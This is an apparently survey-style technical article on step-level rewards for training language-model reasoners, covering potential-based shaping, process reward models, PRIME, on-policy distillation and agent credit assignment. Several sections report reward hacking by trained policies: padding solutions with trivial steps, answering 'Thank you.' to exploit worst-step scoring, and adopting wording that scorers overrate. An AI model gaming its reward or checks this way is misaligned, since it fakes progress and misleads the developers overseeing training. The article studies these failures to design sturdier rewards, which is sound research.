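A much older result about reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner, implies that the change in value is safe to use. A badly chosen extra reward can change the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, retells a 1998 case in which researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward each time it headed towards the goal.

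Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged if it has this form:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Action a leads from state s to state s′. Φ is the potential, any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, later rewards count in full and the bonus is the change in potential. The bicycle would then lose as much bonus by moving away from the goal as it gained by moving towards it.

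Suppose the potential is the estimated chance of solving a problem. It starts at 0.3, rises to 0.8 after the first step and falls to 0.6 after the second, and the third step gives the right answer. The first two steps earn the changes in potential, +0.5 and −0.2. The potential must be zero once the rollout ends, so the last step earns the outcome reward of 1 minus the previous potential of 0.6, which is +0.4. The three rewards add up to 0.7. Every correct rollout for this problem earns that total, and every wrong one earns −0.3. The bonuses change when the policy receives reward but don't change which answers earn more.

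There is a close link with the variance argument. From any step onward, the shaped rewards add up to the outcome reward minus the potential at that point:

Gₜ = R − Φ(sₜ)

This is the policy gradient with a baseline that depends on the text so far. Shaping of this kind therefore changes the noise in the updates but not their average. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves a similar result for learners that store estimates of Q. Adding the bonus has the same effect on their updates as starting them with better estimates, so it gives them a head start towards the same goal. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, but finding that function is most of the original problem.

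Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any other kind of added reward, apart from rescaling the original one, can make the best policy worse unless more is known about the task. According to *Reward Shaping*, the converse relies on an assumption about how states can lead to one another, and Devlin and Kudenko extended the original guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. That extension matters for language models because developers may retrain a scorer as the policy improves.

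Many step rewards used in practice, such as summed step scores, do not have this form. Rewarding progress without penalizing setbacks lets a policy collect reward by repeatedly making a mistake and fixing it, much as the bicycle rode in circles. Crediting each step with only its own bonus, not later ones, can discourage steps that look unhelpful at first but make a solution possible.

If a developer follows the formula and uses a reliable answer check as the outcome reward, even an inaccurate scorer can serve as the potential. The scorer's errors may make training slower and noisier, but they cannot make a wrong answer worth more than a right one.

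## Step rewards inside reinforcement learning, 2025–2026

DeepSeek dropped step scores from R1's training without publishing the experiments behind the decision. Other teams have published their experiments with step scores, mostly on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Their results depend more on how they combined the step scores with each other and with the answer check than on whether they used step scores.

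### Adding up the scores

Reinforcement learning software normally adds up all the rewards in a rollout. Suppose a process reward model (PRM) gives the three steps of a wrong solution scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The policy could fix the bad step, but it could also add five harmless steps, such as restating the question, that score 0.9 each. If the extra steps come at the end, they have these effects on different ways of turning step scores into one number:

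| Way of combining the scores | Three steps | With five harmless steps added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Last step | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Lowest score | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The sum is the easiest to exploit, because any step with a positive score raises it.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. The reward combined an answer check with summed step scores from a PRM, which they had trained on labels generated automatically by *Math-Shepherd*'s method. A right answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1, so six steps scored at 0.9 earned 5.4 points, more than the reward for solving the problem.

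The policy learned to write long strings of trivial steps. In one rollout, the step "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, later steps shrank to single words and an emoji, and the total reward came to 146. The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training. Training on the answer check alone raised this to 30.6%. When the summed step scores were added to the reward, accuracy dropped to 11.2% after one pass through the data and kept falling after that.

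Normalising the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* did, only delayed the drop in accuracy. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step or dividing by the length did not reliably fix the problem either, because some repetitive solutions still scored higher than the correct one they were built from.

The team found two changes that worked. One of them, clipping, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and one that scored 0.2 gets −0.6, so padding a solution with extra steps brings no reward.

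The other change gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score, and gives the last step nothing beyond the answer check. The step rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow, because the other scores cancel. This differs slightly from potential-based shaping because the first step's score stays in the total. But that score is at most 1 point, against 5 for a right answer, so it cannot give a wrong answer a higher total reward than a right one.

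### Scoring by the worst step

When developers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule during training. Its method, PURE, gives the lowest score in the rollout to the worst step and to every step before it, because those steps led up to it. Every step after the worst one gets zero. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, all three get 0.2, and any padding added afterwards gets zero.

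Standard software still adds rewards, so PURE rescales them first:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the score of step i and T is a constant, which the team set to 0.1. The formula puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. The three steps in the example then add up to 0.201, and five harmless extra steps raise the total only to 0.204.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, OpenAI's set of human step labels, and compared the two rules on Qwen2.5 models. With summed scores, training collapsed after about 25 updates, even when the reward also included answer checks. The PRM scored planning steps above zero and faulty solution steps below zero, so the policy learned to write plans without solving the problems. By update 80, the 7-billion-weight mathematics model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training.

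Worst-step scoring kept training stable for more than 200 updates, but it did not prevent reward hacking. When the policy learned only from step scores, its accuracy fell sharply at update 270 while its reward kept rising. It had learned to answer with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. These replies contain no wrong step, so their lowest score is high. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so the score doesn't depend on whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this reward hacking in every run that used step scores alone, and consider it unavoidable with this type of PRM.

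Checking the answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems was enough to prevent it, and training was about as stable as with checks on all 8,000.

Small choices in the algorithm also created new loopholes. One version compared the scores in each rollout with the average step score in the other rollouts. This unintentionally penalised solutions with more steps, so the policy wrote its whole solution as one step, and the PRM's scores could no longer show where an error was.

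In another run, the team doubled the weight of the step scores. Around update 361, the answer check began to accept some long and highly repetitive solutions, and training collapsed within five updates. The PRM did not catch the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it. The team also tried giving no reward to solutions that an automatic test flagged as repetitive, but this did not help much because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the test missed.

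### Training on step scores alone

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how far a policy can exploit a PRM when no answer check holds it back. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from the 2024 AIME contest, using two different PRMs:

| PRM | Score used for the whole rollout | Reward reached | Accuracy | What the policy learned to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
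| Skywork, 1.5 billion weights | last step | above 0.8 | 3–4% at its peak | elaborate but faulty reasoning |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7 billion weights | worst step | 1.0 | 0% | one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step |

The paper's abstract combines the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. Worst-step scoring was used only with the Qwen PRM, and it failed within the first 100 updates, as in PURE, because a sentence that makes no mathematical claim contains no mistake to penalize.

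The Skywork run failed in a less obvious way. Its average reward on held-out AIME problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, came from wording that the PRM scored more highly. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy stayed so low that this part may not reflect better reasoning either.

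Earlier in the study, rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed the scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs. A PRM can therefore seem insensitive to style on ordinary text but still reward style once a policy has found phrases that score well.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the Qwen PRM averages 73.5 on *ProcessBench*, which tests whether a model can locate the first wrong step, while the Skywork PRM averages 36.4. Although the Qwen PRM was better at finding errors, it produced the more complete collapse. A high score did not prevent this because *ProcessBench* contains attempts at solutions and does not test what happens when a policy stops attempting them.

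*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the training data. A wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first serious mistake. If labelers stop at a mistake in the seventh step, they produce six positive labels and one negative. A PRM trained on such data tends to give too much credit to fluent and plausible steps.

These runs are a severe test because the policy was small, could solve almost none of the problems, and had no outcome reward. An answer check would also have given it very little to learn from. The study is strong evidence against using these PRMs as the only reward, but it doesn't show that they are harmful when combined with an answer check.

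### PRIME

PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, keeps its scorer up to date with the policy without any step labels. The scorer is a language model that learns only from answer checks but produces a reward for every token:

r(yₜ) = β log [π_φ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

Here π_φ is the scorer, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. This is DPO's log-ratio, applied to one token at a time. With β at 0.05, if the scorer gives a token a probability of 0.60 and the reference model gives it 0.20, the token's reward is 0.05 × log 3, or about +0.055. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.20, the reward is about −0.069.

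The program adds up these rewards over the whole answer and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability that the answer is right. A total of +1.5, for example, gives a probability of 82%. The program then checks the answer and adjusts the scorer to move its prediction towards the result, so training doesn't require anyone to label individual tokens or steps.

The idea came from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which tested such scorers by having them choose among finished MATH solutions. Adding step labels to the scorer's training brought no further improvement in those tests. PRIME uses the scores to train a policy, in rounds:

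1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks them.
2. The program discards prompts that turned out to be too easy or too hard.
3. The scorer learns from the remaining answers and their checks, and assigns a reward to every token.
4. Each token's advantage combines the rewards from that token onward with the result of the answer check, both compared with the other answers to the same prompt.
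5. The policy is updated with PPO's clipped objective.

The policy and the scorer start as copies of the same model, so every token's reward is zero at first. Cui and colleagues also tried a scorer first trained on 500,000 extra examples. It was initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but when they kept it fixed, its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed. Scorers that were updated on the policy's latest answers became more accurate. The scorer without the extra training also trained the policy better than the one with it, even when both were updated. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because that scorer was trained only on the policy's own answers.

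Updating the scorer needs no new labels, because the program has already checked the answers to train the policy. The updates do add computation. On the team's eight GPUs, a training step took 680 seconds, 28% longer than the 531 seconds for training on answer checks alone.

### Where PRIME's gain comes from

One of Cui and colleagues' own experiments casts doubt on the idea that PRIME works by improving credit assignment. They used the same scorer in two ways. If R is the answer check, Vₜ is the sum of the scorer's rewards before token t, and V_end is the sum over the whole answer, the advantages are:

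scorer as a baseline: R − Vₜ

scorer as a reward: R + V_end − Vₜ

Using the scorer as a reward worked much better. But the two formulas differ only by V_end, which is the same for every token in the answer, so they contain the same information about where the score rose or fell. The extra term may help by grading whole answers more finely than right or wrong. It may also cancel noise, since Vₜ is on a different scale from R and makes a poor baseline. Either way, the experiment does not show that the gain comes from finding the good steps.

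Because V_end can be nonzero, PRIME's reward is not potential-based shaping, which requires the potential to be zero at the end. An inaccurate scorer could therefore give a wrong answer a high total reward, which is another reason to keep updating the scorer with the answer checks.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object more generally that training constrains only the sum of the token rewards. If the rewards for a correct answer should add up to +2, the scorer could give all of it to the line that solved the problem, spread it evenly, or put it on the word "Therefore". All three fit the answer check equally well, so the scorer can learn to credit formatting or other features that merely tend to accompany right answers.

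The experiments used scorers built on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights. An implicit PRM of the kind used in PRIME scored 25.4 on *ProcessBench*. The proposed alternative, a scorer trained to predict the outcome from every partial answer, scored 39.1. The difference was much smaller when the scorers chose among finished answers, with accuracies of 26.3% and 28.1% respectively. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels had shown the same pattern.

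The better step scores also seemed to help in training. GRPO with the new scorer reached an average accuracy of 16.3%, compared with 14.0% when the scorer came from DPO. Because these scorers are language models, they can also rate likely tokens that the policy did not choose. Adding updates for those tokens raised accuracy only slightly, to 16.7%.

This criticism applies less directly to PRIME than the *ProcessBench* scores suggest. That test uses solutions written by other models in other formats, while PRIME's scorer evaluates the policy's own answers and continues to be trained on them. The results also come from a very small model and from researchers proposing a replacement. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that PRIME's token rewards show where the reasoning went right or wrong.

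### Letting the answer check decide

*VeriGate* gives the answer check stricter priority over step scores. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. It uses step scores only when every answer is wrong, because GRPO then has no training signal.

Models often fail to produce a single right answer to a prompt, even over several samples. *VeriGate* reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 produced no right answer for 45.6% of MATH prompts, and still produced none for 39.9% after a pass of GRPO training. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the figures were 82.9% and 78.2%.

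In such a group, *VeriGate* gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones. It then subtracts the mean of these sums across the whole group and divides by their standard deviation. Its developers prove that a policy gains nothing by shifting or scaling all the sums for a prompt in the same way.

The proof does not cover a trick that appears in only some of the answers. Suppose one wrong answer has three steps and another has six, and every step scores 0.5. The sums at their first steps are 1.5 and 3.0, and the average of the sums at all nine steps is 1.5. The longer answer's first step gets a positive advantage and the shorter answer's first step gets zero, although the PRM rated every step the same. The gate limits the damage, because the answer check takes over as soon as the policy finds a right answer.

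A harder problem is that the gate turns on the PRM where the PRM is likely to be least accurate. In *VeriGate*'s measurements, PRM scores separated right from wrong solutions reasonably well on the 500 MATH test problems, but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where many correct solutions scored low. The method should therefore work best on problems that are too hard for the policy but not for the PRM. The paper's abstract reports gains in average accuracy of about 20% for a 1.5-billion-weight model and 12% for a 7-billion-weight one, but it is unclear from the abstract whether these are relative gains or percentage points.

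PROF, a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues, uses step scores to choose which rollouts to train on, rather than as a reward. It keeps right answers with high average step scores and wrong answers with low ones, so right answers reached by bad reasoning tend to drop out of training. Padding might help a right answer get selected, but it cannot earn a wrong answer a reward. However, the policy has to generate rollouts that the filter discards, and filtering cannot create a training signal when every answer is wrong.

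A developer can also use the answer check to set the direction of every update and the step scores to set only its size. In a correct solution, training would then reinforce the decisive line more than a restatement of the question, but it could not reward any line in a wrong solution, whatever that line's score.

Another option is to keep the correct opening steps of a wrong solution and penalise only what follows. In the pencil problem, the two correct lines before "72 − 60 = 14" would not be penalised. This makes better use of a failed rollout, but it needs a PRM that can locate the first error, and automatically labelled PRMs have been weak at this. If the PRM marks the error too late, the policy will keep the faulty step.

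### How much step scores added

Three of these studies trained the same policy with and without step scores. The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Study and policy | Tests | Answer check only | Step scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Xu and colleagues, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | MATH | 30.6 | not tested | 31.4 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | five in mathematics | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
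| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | five in mathematics | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | five in mathematics | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Cui and colleagues, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B | five in mathematics, two in code | 38.1 | not tested | 41.0 |

Two averages in the table differ from the published ones because they are recalculated from the individual scores. Cheng and colleagues report 49.3 for their largest mathematics model trained only on step scores, but its five scores average 48.3, the same as with answer checks. Cui and colleagues report 36.9 for training on answer checks, but the seven scores they list average 38.1. Using 38.1 reduces PRIME's lead after 240 updates from 4.1 points to 2.9.

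Combining the two kinds of reward gave the best result every time, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the published tables give one score per method, with no spread across repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues also report the score of the best version saved during training, which hides any later collapse.

Some of the tests are also small. The five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, where the model trained with the combined reward solved nine more than the one trained with answer checks. Without that set, the lead is 0.6 points. The leads of 3.8 and 2.7 points on the other two models are spread more evenly across the tests.

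The gain in the study by Gao, Xu and colleagues is less than one point, or about 43 of 5,000 problems. Their results for five other models give it some support, since the corrected step scores did better than answer checks on all but one of the reported measures. Adding a reward model that scored only the finished answer left accuracy unchanged at 30.6%, which makes sense if the answer check already supplies everything that model could contribute.

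The evidence for code is weaker. After 240 updates, PRIME solved 31.1% of the problems in LeetCode, a set of programming exercises, compared with 28.3% for answer checks. On LiveCodeBench, a set drawn from programming contests, the figures were 27.5% and 26.7%. The study's answer check for code already gave partial credit for the share of tests passed, so step scores had less to add.

The claimed gains in sample efficiency are larger. PURE needed about 30% as many updates as training with answer checks to reach the same accuracy on the MATH test problems, and PRIME needed 40% as many to reach the same training reward. Each update used the same number of rollouts, so both methods also needed proportionally fewer rollouts.

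These savings translate into total computation very differently. PURE's saving leaves out the computation its PRM required and the human labels used to train it. Those labels came from PRM800K, which covers most of MATH, so people had already graded solutions to nearly all of the 8,000 problems on which PURE trained. Even the runs without answer checks therefore relied on substantial human supervision. The clipped and differenced scores also relied on an outside model with 7 billion weights, which generated eight completions for every step used to train the PRM.

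PRIME trains its scorer during the run, from the same answer checks, so its total doesn't leave out any earlier scorer training. It needs 2.5 times fewer updates, and although each update takes longer, it saves nearly half the training time on the same hardware. This is the strongest of these results on total-compute efficiency, although it is measured by reward during training and not by test accuracy.

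When Cui and colleagues gave both methods more computation, PRIME stayed ahead, by 3.7% with 800 rounds of training and by about 4.4% with 16 answers per prompt instead of four. It also improved GRPO, PPO and the simplest policy gradient. These runs all used short solutions and one family of 7-billion-weight models, so they do not show whether the saving would hold at DeepSeek's scale, where rollouts are many times longer.

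## Learning from a teacher's judgement of every token, 2025–2026

PURE and PRIME needed a specially trained scorer. On-policy distillation gets its scores from an ordinary language model, called the teacher, which is usually larger or better trained than the policy. The policy, called the student, writes a rollout. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method needs no reward model and can work without checking answers.

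### Scoring the student's own text

In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* set out a simple version. If π is the student and yₜ is the token at position t, the token's advantage is

Aₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | earlier text) − log π(yₜ | earlier text)

Averaged over everything the student might write next, this is minus the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_teacher(y)]

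The sum covers all possible next tokens y, and "reverse" means that the average uses the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's.

Suppose the student is working on the pencil problem and has written "72 − 60 =", and only two next tokens are possible:

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.60 | 0.98 | +0.49 |
| 14 | 0.40 | 0.02 | −3.00 |

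The update makes the token 12 more likely whichever token the student writes. The divergence is 0.40 × 3.00 − 0.60 × 0.49 = 0.90, and it falls to zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities match. This is the KL penalty from preference training, with the teacher in place of the reference model and no other reward. Implementing it in software that already has a KL penalty can take a one-line change.

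The scores can show where an answer went wrong. In one of the company's examples, the student model treated a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The largest penalties fell on the tokens that began the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from the text before it.

Each token's advantage here ignores the token's effect on later tokens. Including that effect would be more correct mathematically, but Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit in practice. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog summary of a paper on the method's failures, describes the token-by-token estimate as surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

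### Learning from its own mistakes

A student can also learn by imitating texts that the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek's smaller models did with R1's solutions. These texts also provide a target for every token, but the student isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake that never occurs in the teacher's texts, then after 100 steps there is a 63% chance that it has made at least one and is continuing from text unlike anything in its training.

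On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang described the same problem in robotics, where a gust of wind can push a machine off the path it learned. DAgger, an older algorithm that inspired Thinking Machines Lab's work, has an expert label the situations the learner reaches, so the learner also gets examples of how to return to the path.

AlphaGo Zero also learned from a better distribution over moves for every position it reached, but its targets improved as the player did. Jang's Go program relabelled random old positions with new searches by its current network. A fixed teacher does not improve, so once the student matches it, every advantage is zero and learning stops, even on problems the teacher gets wrong.

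A teacher with higher test scores may also have little to teach its student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the method works only if the two have compatible patterns of thinking and the teacher has abilities beyond those the student has already seen in training.

### Who paid for the teacher

Thinking Machines Lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion weights, to imitate solutions to 400,000 problems. This brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME contest, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised it to 70%. The company made two comparisons of its own and quoted a third from Alibaba's Qwen3 report:

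| Comparison | Alternative | On-policy distillation | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising AIME from 60% to 70% | imitating solutions to 2 million problems | about 77,000 problems | 9–30 times less computation |
| Qwen3 report, AIME | reinforcement learning: 67.6% after 17,920 GPU-hours | 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours | about 10 times fewer GPU-hours |
| Reproducing a policy trained by reinforcement learning | reinforcement learning: 70 updates | under 10 updates | 50–100 times less computation |

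The company extrapolated the first alternative rather than running it. Its saving is 9-fold if the teacher's solutions already exist, and 30-fold if writing them is included.

None of the three comparisons seems to include the computation used to train the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab counts the computation the teacher uses to score rollouts or write solutions, but not its training. Alibaba's 1,800 hours are very unlikely to include the teacher's training either, since reinforcement learning on the small student alone took ten times as long.

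Leaving out the teacher's training matters most for the 50–100-fold saving. In that experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. If the teacher's full run of reinforcement learning is included, the first student takes 1–2% more compute than reinforcement learning alone, and ten similar students taught by the same teacher take 8 to 9 times less compute than ten separate runs.

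Thinking Machines Lab suggests that the results show process supervision and dense rewards could make learning about ten times more efficient. It says this matches earlier reinforcement learning results in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, but that study used its reward model only to choose among finished answers. The distillation experiment had good token scores only because the teacher had already learned the task. The results better fit the company's other explanation, that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies the strategy without repeating the search.

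The saving is more convincing when a suitable teacher already exists. In another experiment, the company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents mixed with ordinary chats, and the model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B brought that score back to 83%, while its score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

### The same model as teacher and student

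Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger model. The teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt also contains a worked solution, an error message or some other help. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version SDPO:

1. The model writes several attempts at a question, and a program tests them.
2. The program builds a new prompt for each attempt. It contains the question and a correct attempt from the same group or, if there is none, the error message from the failed attempt.
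3. With this prompt in place, the model gives new probabilities for the tokens of the original attempt. It writes no new text.
4. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the help, towards the new ones.

In one example, a user asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then gave the feedback "Don't include n." With that comment in the prompt, the model's probabilities changed mainly at the part of the code that set the end of the range, even though nobody had supplied a corrected program.

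On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many rollouts. Scoring each attempt a second time adds little computation because scoring an attempt is much faster than generating it.

The team also tested SDPO on science questions and tool use, where the program returned only right or wrong and correct attempts served as the feedback. After five hours of training on the same hardware, SDPO averaged about 70% across ten combinations of model and task, compared with about 67% for GRPO, and scored higher on seven of them. On chemistry questions, SDPO took 50 minutes to bring one model to the accuracy that GRPO reached in five hours. These comparisons are based on training time, and SDPO needs no separate teacher, so they are better evidence of overall efficiency than Thinking Machines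 Lab's figures.

Only part of the gain comes from better credit assignment. Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's token scores over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage, as in GRPO. This version did worse than full SDPO but clearly beat GRPO. The error messages and correct attempts therefore helped even when they did not show which tokens to change.

SDPO can also learn before it has found a correct answer, when GRPO has no signal. The team trained the model separately on each of nine very hard programming problems. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model.

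The method depends on a model that can make good use of feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

A self-teacher can improve during training, much as AlphaGo Zero's search did, but the benefit here was small. The best accuracy was 48.8% when the teacher's weights stayed fixed and 50.6% when they slowly followed the student's. Using the latest student directly as the teacher gave 36.1%, and training eventually broke down.

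The teacher's prompt can also reduce the variety of the student's answers. When the team added the original attempt to this prompt, the teacher reproduced the same program output 30% of the time, compared with 10% without it. The trained student's accuracy was 44.5% instead of 48.3%, and its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, fell from 0.38 to 0.23.

### Too confident to reason well

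SDPO's answers were over three times shorter than GRPO's on average, which Hübotter and colleagues took as a sign of more efficient reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that in mathematics this brevity can do harm. They gave a 7-billion-weight reasoning model different amounts of help with 100 problems and counted words of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe":

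| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that can see the full solution doesn't need to hesitate or try alternatives. A student that copies its answers loses these habits, which it needs when it has to find the solution itself. The team trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers written with the full solution in view, and its AIME accuracy fell from 54.8% to 20.2%. After training on 800 correct answers written without seeing the solution, its accuracy was 51.0%.

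Training the same model with SDPO on 14,000 varied mathematics problems with full solutions caused similar damage. Its AIME accuracy fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. To test the cause, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on words that express doubt. Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, though by less than with SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing doubt causes part of the harm.

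Task variety probably explains the difference between these results and SDPO's successes. The chemistry set contains only six main types of question. The LiveCodeBench experiment trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with half of the tests held back, so it does not show how well the model would do on new problems. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems, SDPO learned quickly from up to 128 but fell behind GRPO at 512.

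Distillation can also be used to shorten a model's reasoning. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), which describes a new feature in a training tool, reports that a version of Qwen3.5 learned a teacher's shorter style without losing performance.

### Whether the solution does the teaching

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, give the teacher a reference solution for every problem and train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. These probabilities differed from the student's far more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones, so the team capped how much any one vocabulary entry could contribute to the training loss.

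On a model with 1.7 billion weights, their method beat GRPO on all the contest tests after the same number of updates. Its rollouts stopped at 1,024 tokens, while GRPO's could run to 16,000. This greatly reduces the amount of text generated in training, but the comparison leaves out the work of producing the reference solutions. GRPO also stalled because more than half of its batches soon contained no difference in reward. Discarding groups without such differences, as DAPO does, might have narrowed the gap.

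Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested how much of the benefit comes from the solution, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. When the teacher wrote answers itself, seeing the solution helped a great deal. On problems the 4-billion-weight model almost never solved, accuracy rose from 1% to 64%. The teacher also recovered from a student's error more often when it saw the solution.

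But even with the solution, teachers flagged only 13–25.5% of partial answers that contained a mistake. The student learns from the teacher's token probabilities rather than its explicit judgements, so Qiu and Agarwal also examined those probabilities, which did not reliably favour correct answers over wrong ones. A teacher that can solve a problem may therefore give poor guidance on a student's half-finished attempt.

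Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a separate block of reasoning before they answer. The largest gains came when the teacher used thinking mode and the student did not. The teacher did not need to see the solution to produce these gains. Among models with 4 and 8 billion weights, students whose teachers saw only the problem finished 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points ahead of those whose teachers also saw the solution. When teacher and student used the same mode, the method gave no lasting improvement.

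In these experiments, the student gained mostly from a better mode of reasoning that the model already had. The audit's main tests cover mathematics with full solutions, so error messages could still teach a model something new about its code.

### Merging specialists in released models

The 2025 Qwen3 report describes on-policy distillation as a way to improve a small model's reasoning with less compute. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 Xiaomi report among the works in which learning from a strong teacher beat reinforcement learning in both performance and training efficiency.

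DeepSeek used distillation for another purpose in DeepSeek-V4, to merge specialist models into one. VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure vendor, draws on a 2026 paper to argue for merging specialists by on-policy distillation. It says that averaging the specialists' weights is unstable, that a single reinforcement learning run on everything can make progress in one area harm another, and that training on one area after another makes the model forget earlier ones. It adds that teams can train the specialists in parallel. DeepSeek trains its specialists with reinforcement learning, so distillation does not replace it.

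## Step rewards for agents that act over many turns, 2025–2026

PURE and PRIME were tested on problems that a model answers in a single response. An agent, a language model that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal, works in turns. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and chooses an action, the software carries out the action, and the model sees the result. The natural step to reward is therefore one whole turn.

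Agents also produce much longer rollouts. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), they run for 10 to more than 100 turns and often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up for SWE-bench, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a 64-turn rollout fails because of one bad command in the third turn, GRPO penalises the other 63 turns just as much.

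A turn is hard to judge on its own. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must log in before it can post a comment, even though opening the login page takes it away from the page it needs. But a wrong click may take only one press of the back button to undo.

Estimating the value of a step from fresh completions is also harder for agents. A program can continue an algebra solution from the text so far, but to continue a half-finished shopping task it also has to restore the website and the basket. Some actions cannot be undone. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) point out in *Web-Shepherd* that an agent cannot book a non-refundable flight eight times and let a reward model pick the best attempt.

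### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Group-in-group policy optimisation (GiGPO) avoids extra completions by making more use of the rollouts that GRPO already needs. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, noticed that agents working on the same task often reach the same room or web page. The text they write hardly ever repeats, but their surroundings do. GiGPO uses this as follows:

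1. The policy attempts one task eight times from the same starting state.
2. GRPO's formula gives each rollout an advantage.
3. The program finds all visits to the same state, across rollouts or within one, and groups the actions taken there.
4. It gives each action a return, which is the reward that followed, reduced by 5% for every turn of delay.
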